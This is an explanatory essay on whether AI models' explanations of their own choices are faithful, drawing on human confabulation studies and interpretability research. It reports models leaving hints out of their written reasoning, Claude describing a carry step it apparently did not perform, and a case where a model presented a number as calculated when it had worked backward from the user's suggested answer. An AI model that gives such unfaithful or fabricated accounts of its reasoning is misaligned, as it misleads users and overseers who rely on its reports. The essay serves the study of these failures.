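Suppose a man's wife has noticed that he always chooses the brightest flat, and he repeats this to a letting agent on the way to a viewing. If she is right, his explanation is true, and he gives it before he chooses. But he learned it from his wife, not from whatever in him makes the choice.

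The agent plans to recommend the flat with the highest commission and to pretend he chose it for its light. He says he will pick the flat with the best light, and then names flat A. His explanation is false, but he gives it before the recommendation, and both come from the same plan.

Confabulation is giving a sincere-sounding explanation that isn't based on access to the real cause. The agent knows why he picked flat A, so he is lying rather than confabulating. A confabulated explanation can still be true by luck. If a model's explanation for its choice of flat were always the light, regardless of what had happened in the network, the explanation would be true whenever light had decided the choice.

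### How people explain their own choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no access to the causes of their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices with general theories about what makes a person like something. Such explanations are right only when the real cause is one that people would expect.

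Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux worked with a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech and his right hand, and a snowy scene to the right half, which controlled his left hand. Then they asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain had not received the snowy scene, so it had no access to the reason his left hand pointed to the shovel. Gazzaniga calls the system that produces such explanations the interpreter. The case shows that a fluent explanation doesn't require access to the cause, but it is weaker evidence about people whose brain halves can share information.

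Experiments on choice blindness produce similar explanations in people with intact brains. In the original experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two female faces, and the researcher handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that in 3 of the 15 trials the researcher used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants did not report noticing 87% of the swaps at the time, and some gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were, so a listener would have had trouble telling them apart. This doesn't mean that people also made up their reasons for the real choices,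 since anyone describing a photograph in their hand might sound much the same.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the photograph they had rejected after 8 of the 30 choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. The total rose to 92.1% when it included swaps they identified later, after the researchers had explained the swaps and asked which trials were affected. Participants' pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention until afterwards. Ten people mentioned no swaps during the experiment, but eight of them said later that they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. Most of the ten had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

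The effect was weaker with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment. In that version, 23 participants failed to report about a quarter of the swaps at either time. Participants also had five seconds to study each picture, and there was no card trick to persuade them that it must be the one they had chosen. So Grassi and colleagues haven't shown that people in the original experiment noticed most of the swaps. But a participant isn't confabulating if she knows she chose the other photograph and politely finds something nice to say about this one.

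*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can explain their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, which differed in nine attributes such as size and traffic noise, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights for each participant. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Around half of the people choosing homes had relied on only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without such people were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

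Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, who each saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the choosers had no bonus for accuracy. So the choosers probably weren't just inferring their weights from their choices. Specialists had expected the choosers to be less accurate than they were. A sample of 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

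People were worse at reporting how they had turned the weights into a choice, for example by adding everything up or by looking only at the most important attribute. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured personal traits explained the difference.

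These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. Morris and colleagues compared reported and actual weights on nine listed attributes, all of which are sensible reasons for choosing a home. If some participants also favoured whichever home appeared on the right but didn't report it, the comparison wouldn't count that as an error. People could be good at reporting which considerations they weighed but bad at noticing influences they wouldn't regard as considerations. The participants were also told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which people buying stockings, as in Nisbett and Wilson's study, don't usually do.

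The results were much less encouraging in Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choice, where only 12.9% of 471 participants gave their top ranking to the attribute that mattered most in their choices. Random guessing among the nine attributes would match about 11% of the time. But each participant made only 27 choices, which isn't many for estimating nine weights, so some mismatches could come from errors in the estimates rather than in the self-reports.

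### Explaining oneself by interpretation

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people never have direct access to their own beliefs and decisions. On his view, we learn about them through the same ability we use to work out what other people think. We apply it to our own behaviour, circumstances, feelings, mental images and inner speech. For example, if a woman comparing two homes silently complains about a tiny kitchen, she can use the complaint as evidence that size matters to her.

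Carruthers could accept that people know their own weights better than observers do, because the observers saw the choices but didn't hear the inner complaint about the kitchen. Morris and colleagues consider direct introspection a plausible explanation of the difference, but their experiments don't rule out the possibility that people interpret their own behaviour using better evidence than observers have.

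If Carruthers is right, all explanations of our own decisions come from a process separate from the decision, yet many of them are true. Coming from a separate process is therefore a much weaker objection to an explanation than it sounds, and the quality of the evidence is what matters. The speaking half of the split-brain patient's brain knew about the shovel and the chicken's claw but not the snow, so even an excellent interpreter would have given the wrong explanation.

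A model that explains its choice of flat A by interpretation would be like the stranger from the first section, who infers a preference for light from the flats' scores and the letter "A". If the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it would have more to interpret, as the woman does with her inner speech. This would help only if the written reasoning included whatever decided the answer.

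### Causes that models leave out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models mention in their written reasoning an influence deliberately added to the prompt. In some prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, the right answer to every worked example was option A, and in others the user suggested an answer. Both influences made the models more likely to choose the favoured option, and the user's suggestions lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible steps towards the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers and found only one that mentioned the influence.

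Those models are long out of date, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in 2025. They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

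Leaving out a cause isn't the same as stating a wrong one. Suppose a model explains that it chose flat A because it had more light, and flat A was also first in the list. Researchers could swap the order of the flats, and separately rewrite the prompt so that flat A is dark. There are four possible results:

| Choice after swapping the order | Choice after making flat A dark | "I chose A because it had more light" |
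|---|---|---|
| A | B | True, and the order made no difference |
| B | B | True, but leaves out a cause |
| B | A | False |
| A | A | Unclear: either light or position may have been enough, or something else decided |

The experiment by Chen and colleagues resembles swapping the order. It shows that the hint made a difference and that most of the explanations left it out. The stated reasons could still have affected the answers, because a hint might prompt a model to find a good argument for C and then answer C because of that argument. To find out whether the stated reasons are false, researchers would have to change or remove them too, or look inside the network.

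Anthropic's researchers examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and found that its written reasoning matched its computation in some cases but not in others. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was 0.8, and its activations included a step that computed the square root of 64. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 radians by 5. The model can't compute this cosine internally. The user had said that they got 4 as the answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the researchers found that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When they suppressed the activations for the 4 or for the division, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

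In the cosine case, the model left out the hint and also presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation, though the researchers found no sign of one. It wrote this before its final answer, so anyone who checks only whether the reasoning comes before the answer will miss cases like this.

Training can improve a model's answers to some questions about what influences it. In one task from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a hint from a prompt, ran the model again, and trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and to what. This task closely resembles the problem of the unmentioned hint. In another task, the copy learned to describe the kind of text, such as city names, that activates a given direction in the network. Without this training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40 out of 100 for agreement with reference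 descriptions, even when the researchers kept the best of its five attempts. After training on tens of thousands of examples, it scored 76.

Li and colleagues conclude that models don't always have the ability to explain themselves but can learn it. Strictly speaking, their trained copy explains the original model rather than itself, and the reference descriptions come from an automated method that can also be wrong. But if training can raise the score this much, untrained models' poor explanations don't show that models in general can't give better ones. Ordinary training may just have given them little practice at this kind of question.

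### Carrying the 1

The addition mentioned in the first section is the best-known case of a model describing a method it doesn't seem to have used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum by treating the problem roughly as 36 plus something near 60, and gets a total near 92. Another path finds the last digit by looking up what a sum ends in when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and gets 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

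When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the activations that produced "95" in this conversation and found the same paths as before.

This reply could be true at a coarser level. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add to 8, but the answer has a 9 in the tens place because 6 and 9 make more than ten. In any correct method of addition, the ones must affect the tens this way. The rough path does this by starting from 36 and about 60 instead of 30 and 50. If "I carried the 1" only means that the ones raised the tens digit by one, it is true, but it is equally true of a table that lists the answer to every sum, or of someone who adds 60 to 36 and subtracts 1.

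The model's reply is more specific than that. It describes a small causal model of the kind that researchers test with causal abstraction, in which u is the sum of the ones, c is the carried digit and t is the sum of the two original tens digits:

- u = 6 + 9 = 15
- c = 1 if u is at least 10, and otherwise 0
- Answer = 10 × (t + c) + (u − 10c) = 10 × (8 + 1) + 5 = 95

This model gives the right answer for every pair of two-digit numbers, so the reply gets the inputs and outputs right. The reply is a true account of how the network got 95 only if something in the network also has the role of c.

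A patching experiment could distinguish the two methods. Suppose researchers took the network's result for the ones in 31 + 52, which add up to 3 with nothing to carry, and inserted it into 36 + 59 without changing the rough total. A network that carries would now have a ones digit of 3 and no carry, so it would answer 83. A network that combines a rough total near 92 with a last digit of 3 would answer 93.

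Anthropic's researchers did a similar experiment with a journal citation, where the model used the same lookup of 6 and 9 to predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the lookup for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This confirms that the lookup controls the last digit. It doesn't count against carrying, though, because 9 and 9 also make more than ten, so a network that carried would have predicted 1998 too. So the evidence against the model's reply is that the two paths account for the answer and the researchers found no carried digit. Given the limits of their method, this is good evidence but not proof.

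"I carried the 1" could be true of other networks. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) identifies parts of small networks trained to do arithmetic that work out the carry, and altering those parts changes the answer as expected. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found a more limited method in larger language models, which look only one digit ahead for a carry. This is enough for 36 + 59, but in 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the ones, which are two digits away from the hundreds. A model that used this method for 36 + 59 could truthfully report that it had allowed for a carry. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes another method in three mid-sized models, which place numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation.

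### Coarse accounts and wrong ones

Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a case where a coarse explanation is easy to tell from a wrong one. When Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The network represents these numbers as positions on circles. Suppose the model explained, "August is month 8, and 8 plus 6 is 14, which is February." This would be true but coarse, since it leaves out the circles. "I counted through September, October and so on" would be false, even though it leads to the same month and contains no more detail about the network.

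Adding the missing details to a coarse account doesn't contradict it. "I added the two numbers" is still true of Claude's 36 + 59 after we learn that one path estimated the sum and another worked out the last digit. Unless researchers have missed something, "I added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens" is false because it includes a step Claude didn't perform, so it can't be defended as a simplification.

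An explanation can be true and at the right level of detail but still come from a different process than the one that produced the answer. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is, and found that the network first activated "Texas" and then used it to get "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So if Claude explained that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, it would be describing a step that produced the answer. But it could have learned this explanation from geography books, without any access to the step.

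Anthropic suggests that models learn from human writing how to explain sums, and learn separately how to do them. If the same is true of other tasks, a model's explanations will be right only where its method happens to match the one people describe, as it does with Dallas but not with 36 + 59. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is one that people's own theories would lead them to expect.

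### Justifying an answer and explaining how it came about

Perhaps this is too much to expect of explanations. People explain their choices without describing what their neurons did, and we don't usually accuse them of making things up. When they give reasons, they are often trying to show that an answer is right or that a choice was sensible. A mathematician may guess a theorem and then spend a month finding a proof. The proof isn't a fabrication just because it leaves out how the mathematician came to the guess.

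The comparison with neurons is a good reply to anyone who thinks a true explanation has to mention activations. It doesn't defend the model's claim that it carried the 1, because leaving out activations isn't what makes that claim false. Suppose a person works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, then says she carried the 1. Her claim is false because she used a different method, and we can see that without knowing anything about her neurons. She could have described her actual method in just as few words.

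The comparison with the proof is more helpful. The steps Claude listed show that 36 + 59 is 95, and a user can check each of them. If the user had asked why the answer is 95, "6 and 9 make 15, so carry the 1" would have been a good reply. But the user asked how the model got the answer, and the model replied in the first person and the past tense, presenting the steps as what it had done. The mathematician would make the same mistake if she claimed to have discovered the theorem by writing the proof.

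People don't always distinguish between a valid method and the method they used. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" may only want to see a valid method, and a pupil who guessed the answer may describe one. We could read Claude's reply charitably in the same way, as "here is how one gets 95". It would then be true, but we would learn nothing about Claude from it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson drew this distinction for choices in 1963. Someone can have a good reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a woman who likes bright flats might rent one she knows is bright, but only because her ex-husband wanted it. The light justifies her choice, but it would be false to say that she rented the flat because of it. Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it helped to cause the action.

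"Flat A has more light" is a justification, and the prompt alone shows that it is true. It could be a good reason for a tenant to take the flat even if the model picked flat A because it was listed first. "I chose A because I cared more about light" adds the claim that light affected the choice. Showing that more light is a good reason to take the flat does not support that claim.

The difference affects what a user can expect next time. Someone who adds by carrying digits and forgets a carry will answer 85 instead of 95, but won't answer 105. A network that combines a last digit with a rough total could give either, depending on whether its estimate was too low or too high. So a user who believed Claude's account of its method would look for the wrong mistakes. Similarly, a tenant who believes the model chose a flat for its light will expect it to recommend another bright one tomorrow, and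 may be disappointed if it only chose the first in the list.

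## How accurately models report what drives their decisions

Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a single example, from one sum. To measure how often models describe their own decisions correctly, researchers need many decisions whose causes they already know. They usually create these by fine-tuning a model to behave in a certain way, and then ask it about the behaviour.

### Predicting answers and naming tendencies

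Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. A typical question was what the second character of the model's response would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

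The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on questions about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, although it was the more capable model. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

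The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models couldn't usefully predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would sway Llama's answer (76.5% against 74.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, here by working out "Fuji" internally and then reading off the second letter. That would explain why they fail with stories, which are too long to work out in one forward pass. A model could use the same method to predict that it would choose flat A without having any information about why. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that one model may predict itself better than another model predicts it simply because the two differ, for example in their training data.

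Jan Betley and colleagues asked the models they had trained on risky choices, discussed earlier, about their tendencies instead of single answers. In an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers asked a model how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. It answered "Risk-seeking", though nobody had trained it to say so.

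In a passage that *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* quotes, Betley and colleagues write that a model's tendency might cause its description of itself, or that the same training data might cause both. For example, the risky examples could teach a model to pick the gamble and separately teach it to call itself bold. A description such as "risk-seeking" is also coarse. If the only alternative is "risk-averse", a random guess will be right half the time.

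### A hundred characters with random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues asked models to describe in numbers what drove their decisions. They used 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed in the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.

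They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on 50 choices by each character. A training example described two condos and gave the one that Macbeth would choose. The training data never included the weights.

A model may not learn exactly the weights that its trainers intended, and an accurate report has to describe the weights the model actually uses. The researchers therefore had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights from those. If a_i and b_i are the values of attribute i for the two options, they first put the difference on a common scale:

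d_i = (a_i − b_i) / (max_i − min_i)

If ceilings range from 8 to 12 feet, for example, an 11-foot ceiling against a 9-foot one gives 2/4 = 0.5. They then looked for the weights w_i that best fitted the choices in a logistic regression, which is essentially

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅)))

These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line match, and 0 would mean no such relationship.)

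To get the self-reports, the researchers gave the model two options in new conversations and asked it to rate, from −100 to 100, how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They told it not to report its decision. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers. The next two stages, described below, trained the models to report.

| Comparison with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
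|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the model before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports on other characters after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports on untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports on untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

We can get a feel for these numbers by asking how often a sentence like "I cared more about light than quiet" would be true. If weights and reports both followed bell curves with correlation r, a report would put two attributes in the right order with probability

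1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This estimate is rough because the intended weights didn't follow a bell curve. It gives 68% for a correlation of 0.54 and about 77% for 0.75, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on choices alone, the models did much better than chance, but a user who relied on such a sentence would still have been misled in about a third of cases.

### What the controls rule out

A model could guess many ordinary preferences correctly by common sense. For example, it could say it prefers high ceilings because most people do. Random weights make such guesses useless. But training might not have completely replaced a model's common-sense preferences, and a model could have scored above zero by describing what remained of them. To check this, the researchers asked the same questions of the original models, which had not learned the random weights. Their answers were almost unrelated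 to the weights that the fine-tuned models used, so the remaining preferences can't account for much of the scores of 0.54 and 0.50.

A model could also infer its preferences from what it had just chosen, as the stranger does in the example of the flats. Plunkett and colleagues prevented this by collecting choices and reports in separate conversations. They also told the model not to report its decision, which kept it from writing down a choice and then explaining it.

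The researchers next trained the models to give accurate reports. They trained on examples covering 50 of the characters and tested on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The models had learned choices for all 100 characters but saw no correct reports for the 50 in the test. The example reports contained the intended weights instead of the slightly different weights the models had learned. The learned weights probably deviated towards common sense, and the researchers didn't want the models to improve merely by learning to report those deviations.

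The last two rows of the table cover 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, on whom the models had not been trained. For these, the models used the preferences they already associated with each character. Practice at reporting the random preferences also improved their reports of these existing preferences, to not far below the figure of about 0.80 for people choosing homes.

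This last result is useful because nobody has to install a preference before asking about it, but it no longer rules out answers based on common sense. A model that uses common sense to choose Jean Valjean's cereal can also use it to guess how much weight he gives each attribute. The improvement might also come partly from learning how to answer the question, for example by giving negative numbers when an attribute counts against an option. Even so, the model's answers became more accurate, which makes them more useful.

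Plunkett and colleagues say that training on choices may have taught the models, as a side effect, to correctly describe the weights they give to attributes. They don't claim that the models introspected. They also didn't test whether the improvement extends beyond choices between options with several attributes.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they agree that it does not establish the mechanism. Fine-tuning could have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model retrieves when asked. They also point out that anyone who observed enough of the model's choices could estimate the weights behind those choices, as the researchers did, so the model has privileged access only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation.

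A description retrieved from a stored fact can still be grounded in what drives the choice, if the model uses the same stored preference to choose Macbeth's condo and to describe his taste. If training stored the preference separately for choosing and for describing, the description could be just as accurate without being grounded. A correlation between weights and reports can't distinguish these possibilities.

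### Choosing well before describing well

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on models whose parameters they could inspect. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that modifies what each layer computes. They trained it only on the characters' choices, not on any reports.

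The researchers measured two correlations for each character. The first, between the weights behind the model's choices and the weights they intended, shows how well the model learned to choose. The second, between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reports, measures how accurate its self-report is.

Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest described their choices better than chance, presumably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Training on random preferences removed that advantage, and only the largest model began to recover it. In the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, descriptions ended up negatively correlated with choices, so these models tended to say they liked attributes that counted against an option when they chose.

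After adjusting the training settings for the largest model, the researchers saved copies of its adapter at two points in the same training run. At the earlier point, agreement between its choices and the intended preferences was 0.82, but agreement between its reports and its choices was only about 0.25. At the later point, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned most of the intended preferences by the earlier point, but it could describe them well only after much more training on choices.

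A model can learn its preferences from thousands of consistent examples and make good choices, and still describe those choices poorly. The researchers could also compare two nearly identical copies that make similar choices but differ greatly in how well they describe them, a comparison that studies of people can't easily provide.

### Where the network stores a preference

Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another and watched how the choices changed. The later copy of the model responded to removals five or six layers closer to the start of the network than the earlier copy did. The researchers suggest that the preferences had moved towards the start, where the model's existing machinery for putting information into words could use them.

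The order in which a network computes could explain this. Suppose the step that turns a preference into a description happens at layer 40. It can use a preference that enters the computation at layer 35, but not one that enters at layer 50, even though the later preference could still determine whether the model outputs "A" or "B".

To test the idea, the researchers limited which layers could learn a preference. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers had failed to describe its preferences after training on all its layers, so they trained an adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20. The models still chose well, with correlations of at least 0.75, and their reports were much more accurate than after training on all layers.

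Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, which might have explained the result. To check, the researchers left the early layers unchanged and trained only later ones instead. Accuracy was then about zero or negative in every case. This is good evidence that the location of a preference affects whether the model can describe it, because changing the location changed the accuracy. The researchers don't know why preferences move to earlier layers during ordinary training.

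When the largest model could write out its reasoning before reporting its weights, its accuracy stayed fairly high throughout training, without the early collapse, though Atkinson and colleagues tried this on only one training run. The layers may also help explain this, because written reasoning lets information from late layers return to the first layer.

They also tested Google's Gemma 4 models, and only the version with 31 billion parameters combined very good choices with accurate reports. The accuracy of its reports didn't lag behind its choices the way Qwen's had. But removing layers gave a similar result, as the accurate version's preferences were again located early in the network.

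### Whether choosing and reporting use the same parts

If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that determine the choice should also affect the report. Atkinson and colleagues looked for this overlap in 32 pairs of models. Each pair learned the preferences of one new character from the same data. One model started from the earlier copy of the large model, which described its preferences badly, and the other from the later copy. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well, with correlations of at least 0.9, but one reported with an accuracy above 0.9 and the other below 0.3.

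They then used a form of attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the small new adapter mattered for choosing, and separately how much it mattered for reporting. This gives two long lists of scores, u and v, which they compared with the cosine similarity:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (√(u₁² + u₂² + …) × √(v₁² + v₂² + …))

Suppose an adapter had only three parts, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choosing. If the scores for reporting were 3, 0 and 1, the similarity would be 9/10, because the same part contributes most to both tasks. If they were 0, 1 and 3, the similarity would be 1/10.

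The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the scores for reporting and choosing both peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the reporting score also peaked at layer 38, but the choosing score peaked at layer 49, as we would expect if the preference entered too late for the model to describe it.

The researchers then checked these scores with an experiment. They ranked the parts of an adapter by importance for one task, such as choosing, set all but the top few to zero, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task, such as reporting, remained. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to preserve the same share of the effect.

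This is the most direct evidence so far that some accurate reports of preferences are grounded, but it is not proof. The accurate and inaccurate models started from different copies of the large model, so the overlap could reflect some other difference between them. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within a single copy, similarity and accuracy correlated only weakly (about 0.20). A shared part might also do something both tasks need, such as recognising the character's name, although starting from models that had already learned the tasks should have reduced this problem. A stronger test would reverse one preference inside the shared parts and check whether the choice and the report both reverse.

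Atkinson and colleagues say that their method can distinguish groups of models but can't judge an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap. They studied adapters instead of fully retrained models, and artificial preferences that were simple weighted sums. They consider high similarity sufficient evidence that a report is accurate, which may hold in their experiments but can't hold in general, because a model could draw on the right preference and consistently report its opposite.

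They don't consider low similarity strong evidence that a report is inaccurate, and some of their accurate models had low scores. They suggest that the method may have missed the overlap, or that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences accurately through a process that doesn't depend on them. For example, training might give a model one state that makes it choose bright flats and a separate one that makes it output "I care about light". Its reports would be accurate as long as the two agree.

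Later training may change one state and not the other. If a developer fine-tunes the model on choices of quiet flats, a grounded report should change with the preference, while a confabulated report that had been correct might still cite light. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o. They changed its behaviour by further training, without showing it any questions about itself, and then asked it to predict its answers where these had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had therefore at least partly changed with its behaviour, although the same training could have updated two separate states at once.

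### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

Li and colleagues, who ran the hint experiment described earlier, trained models to describe smaller parts of a computation than a set of preferences. In one task, the model had to predict the effect of patching an activation from one run into another. For each task, they compared a model trained to explain itself with a different model trained to explain it. If models have some advantage in explaining themselves, each of the two models should explain itself better than the other can.

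| Model to explain | Task | Explained by a copy of itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Effect of a patch | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Effect of a patch | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Effect of removing a hint | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The scores are the percentage of answers that were exactly right about both whether the output would change and what it would be. Without training, Qwen scored 5% on patches and 9% on hints. Self-explanation also needed less training data. When the task was to describe what activates a direction in Llama's network, Llama reached 71% of its final score for matching the reference descriptions after seeing 0.8% of the training examples. With the same share of examples, Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's.

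Li and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to privileged access, but two of their results suggest that it comes from a shared internal format, which a close relative can also have. In the description task, Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, explained that model about as well as it explained itself, while a much larger Llama with 70 billion parameters did worse. Explainers also generally did better the more similar their activations were to those of the model they explained. Singh and colleagues likewise regard the advantage as a consequence of the architecture, because a model already works with its own kind of activations while a different model has to learn to translate them.

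In the patching experiment, Qwen's score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9% when the researchers trained it without showing it the activation they were going to patch in. Most of its success therefore didn't depend on access to that activation, and could have come from the text of the prompt and what Qwen had learned about how it usually responds.

None of this makes the explanations less useful. A model that can correctly predict that its answer would change without the hint can warn a user about an influence that models often leave out of their explanations. But comparing explainers to see which is better at the task doesn't show whether the better one used the state it described.

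### From fictional characters to ordinary decisions

These experiments show that a sentence like "I gave light twice the weight of quiet" can correctly describe a model's choices, and that models can learn to produce such sentences without anyone showing them the numbers behind those choices. It's less clear what the reported numbers describe inside the network. Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports only with a pattern in behaviour, which dozens of separate rules could also produce. Atkinson and colleagues traced choosing and reporting to overlapping parts of the network, but didn't locate a state holding the weight on light and change it from 80 to 40.

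The models also described how they choose in general, and the researchers checked those descriptions against many choices at once. A good score doesn't show that a model can tell whether light decided a particular choice, or whether two flats were so evenly matched that something trivial decided it.

The preferences belonged to Macbeth and Thor, rather than to the Assistant. When a model describes Macbeth's taste in condos, it may be doing what it does when it describes a character in a novel, except that it learned this character from his choices. If the Assistant is a character too, the same ability might extend to its preferences. But developers train a model directly on how the Assistant should talk, including about itself. When a chatbot says "I care about being fair to both sides", it could have learned the sentence in post-training, whether or not fairness affects its choices. The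 model had no approved description of Macbeth's preferences to fall back on, because the weights on them were random.

An ordinary request also rarely comes with five measured attributes. Suppose a user writes that her son has asthma and asks which of two flats to take. The model has to pick out the mention of damp in one listing, decide how much it matters, and perhaps reject that flat however bright it is. A rule that excludes any damp flat isn't a weighted sum, so five weights might describe the decision badly even if the model reported them perfectly.

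The experiments' format also made reporting easier. The model received the names of the five attributes and had to put a number beside each, so it couldn't leave out a reason or invent one. But when the user asks why it chose flat A, the model has to select the reasons itself. It might rank light, quiet and damp correctly but never mention that it favours whichever flat comes first.

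## Whether a true report must come from looking inward

It is far from obvious that a true explanation of one's own choice has to come from introspection, and philosophers disagree about what introspection is. Still, suppose a model had learned to say "I care about light" and happened to be right. Many people would say that it didn't really know why it chose flat A, because it hadn't looked inward. People are generally thought to learn about their own minds by introspection, so an explanation that comes from anywhere else can seem illegitimate.

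### Three accounts of introspection

In the oldest account, the mind contains a monitor that scans its other states as the eyes scan a room. Singh and colleagues associate this "inner sense" with David Armstrong and contrast it with two rival accounts. Carruthers defends the inferential account, in which people interpret themselves with the skills they use to interpret others. In Alex Byrne's account, people find out what they believe by considering the world outside their minds. A woman who wants to know whether she believes that flat A has more light considers whether flat A has more light. If she decides that it does, she concludes that she believes it. Philosophers call this procedure transparent because she looks through the question about her mind to the question about the flat.

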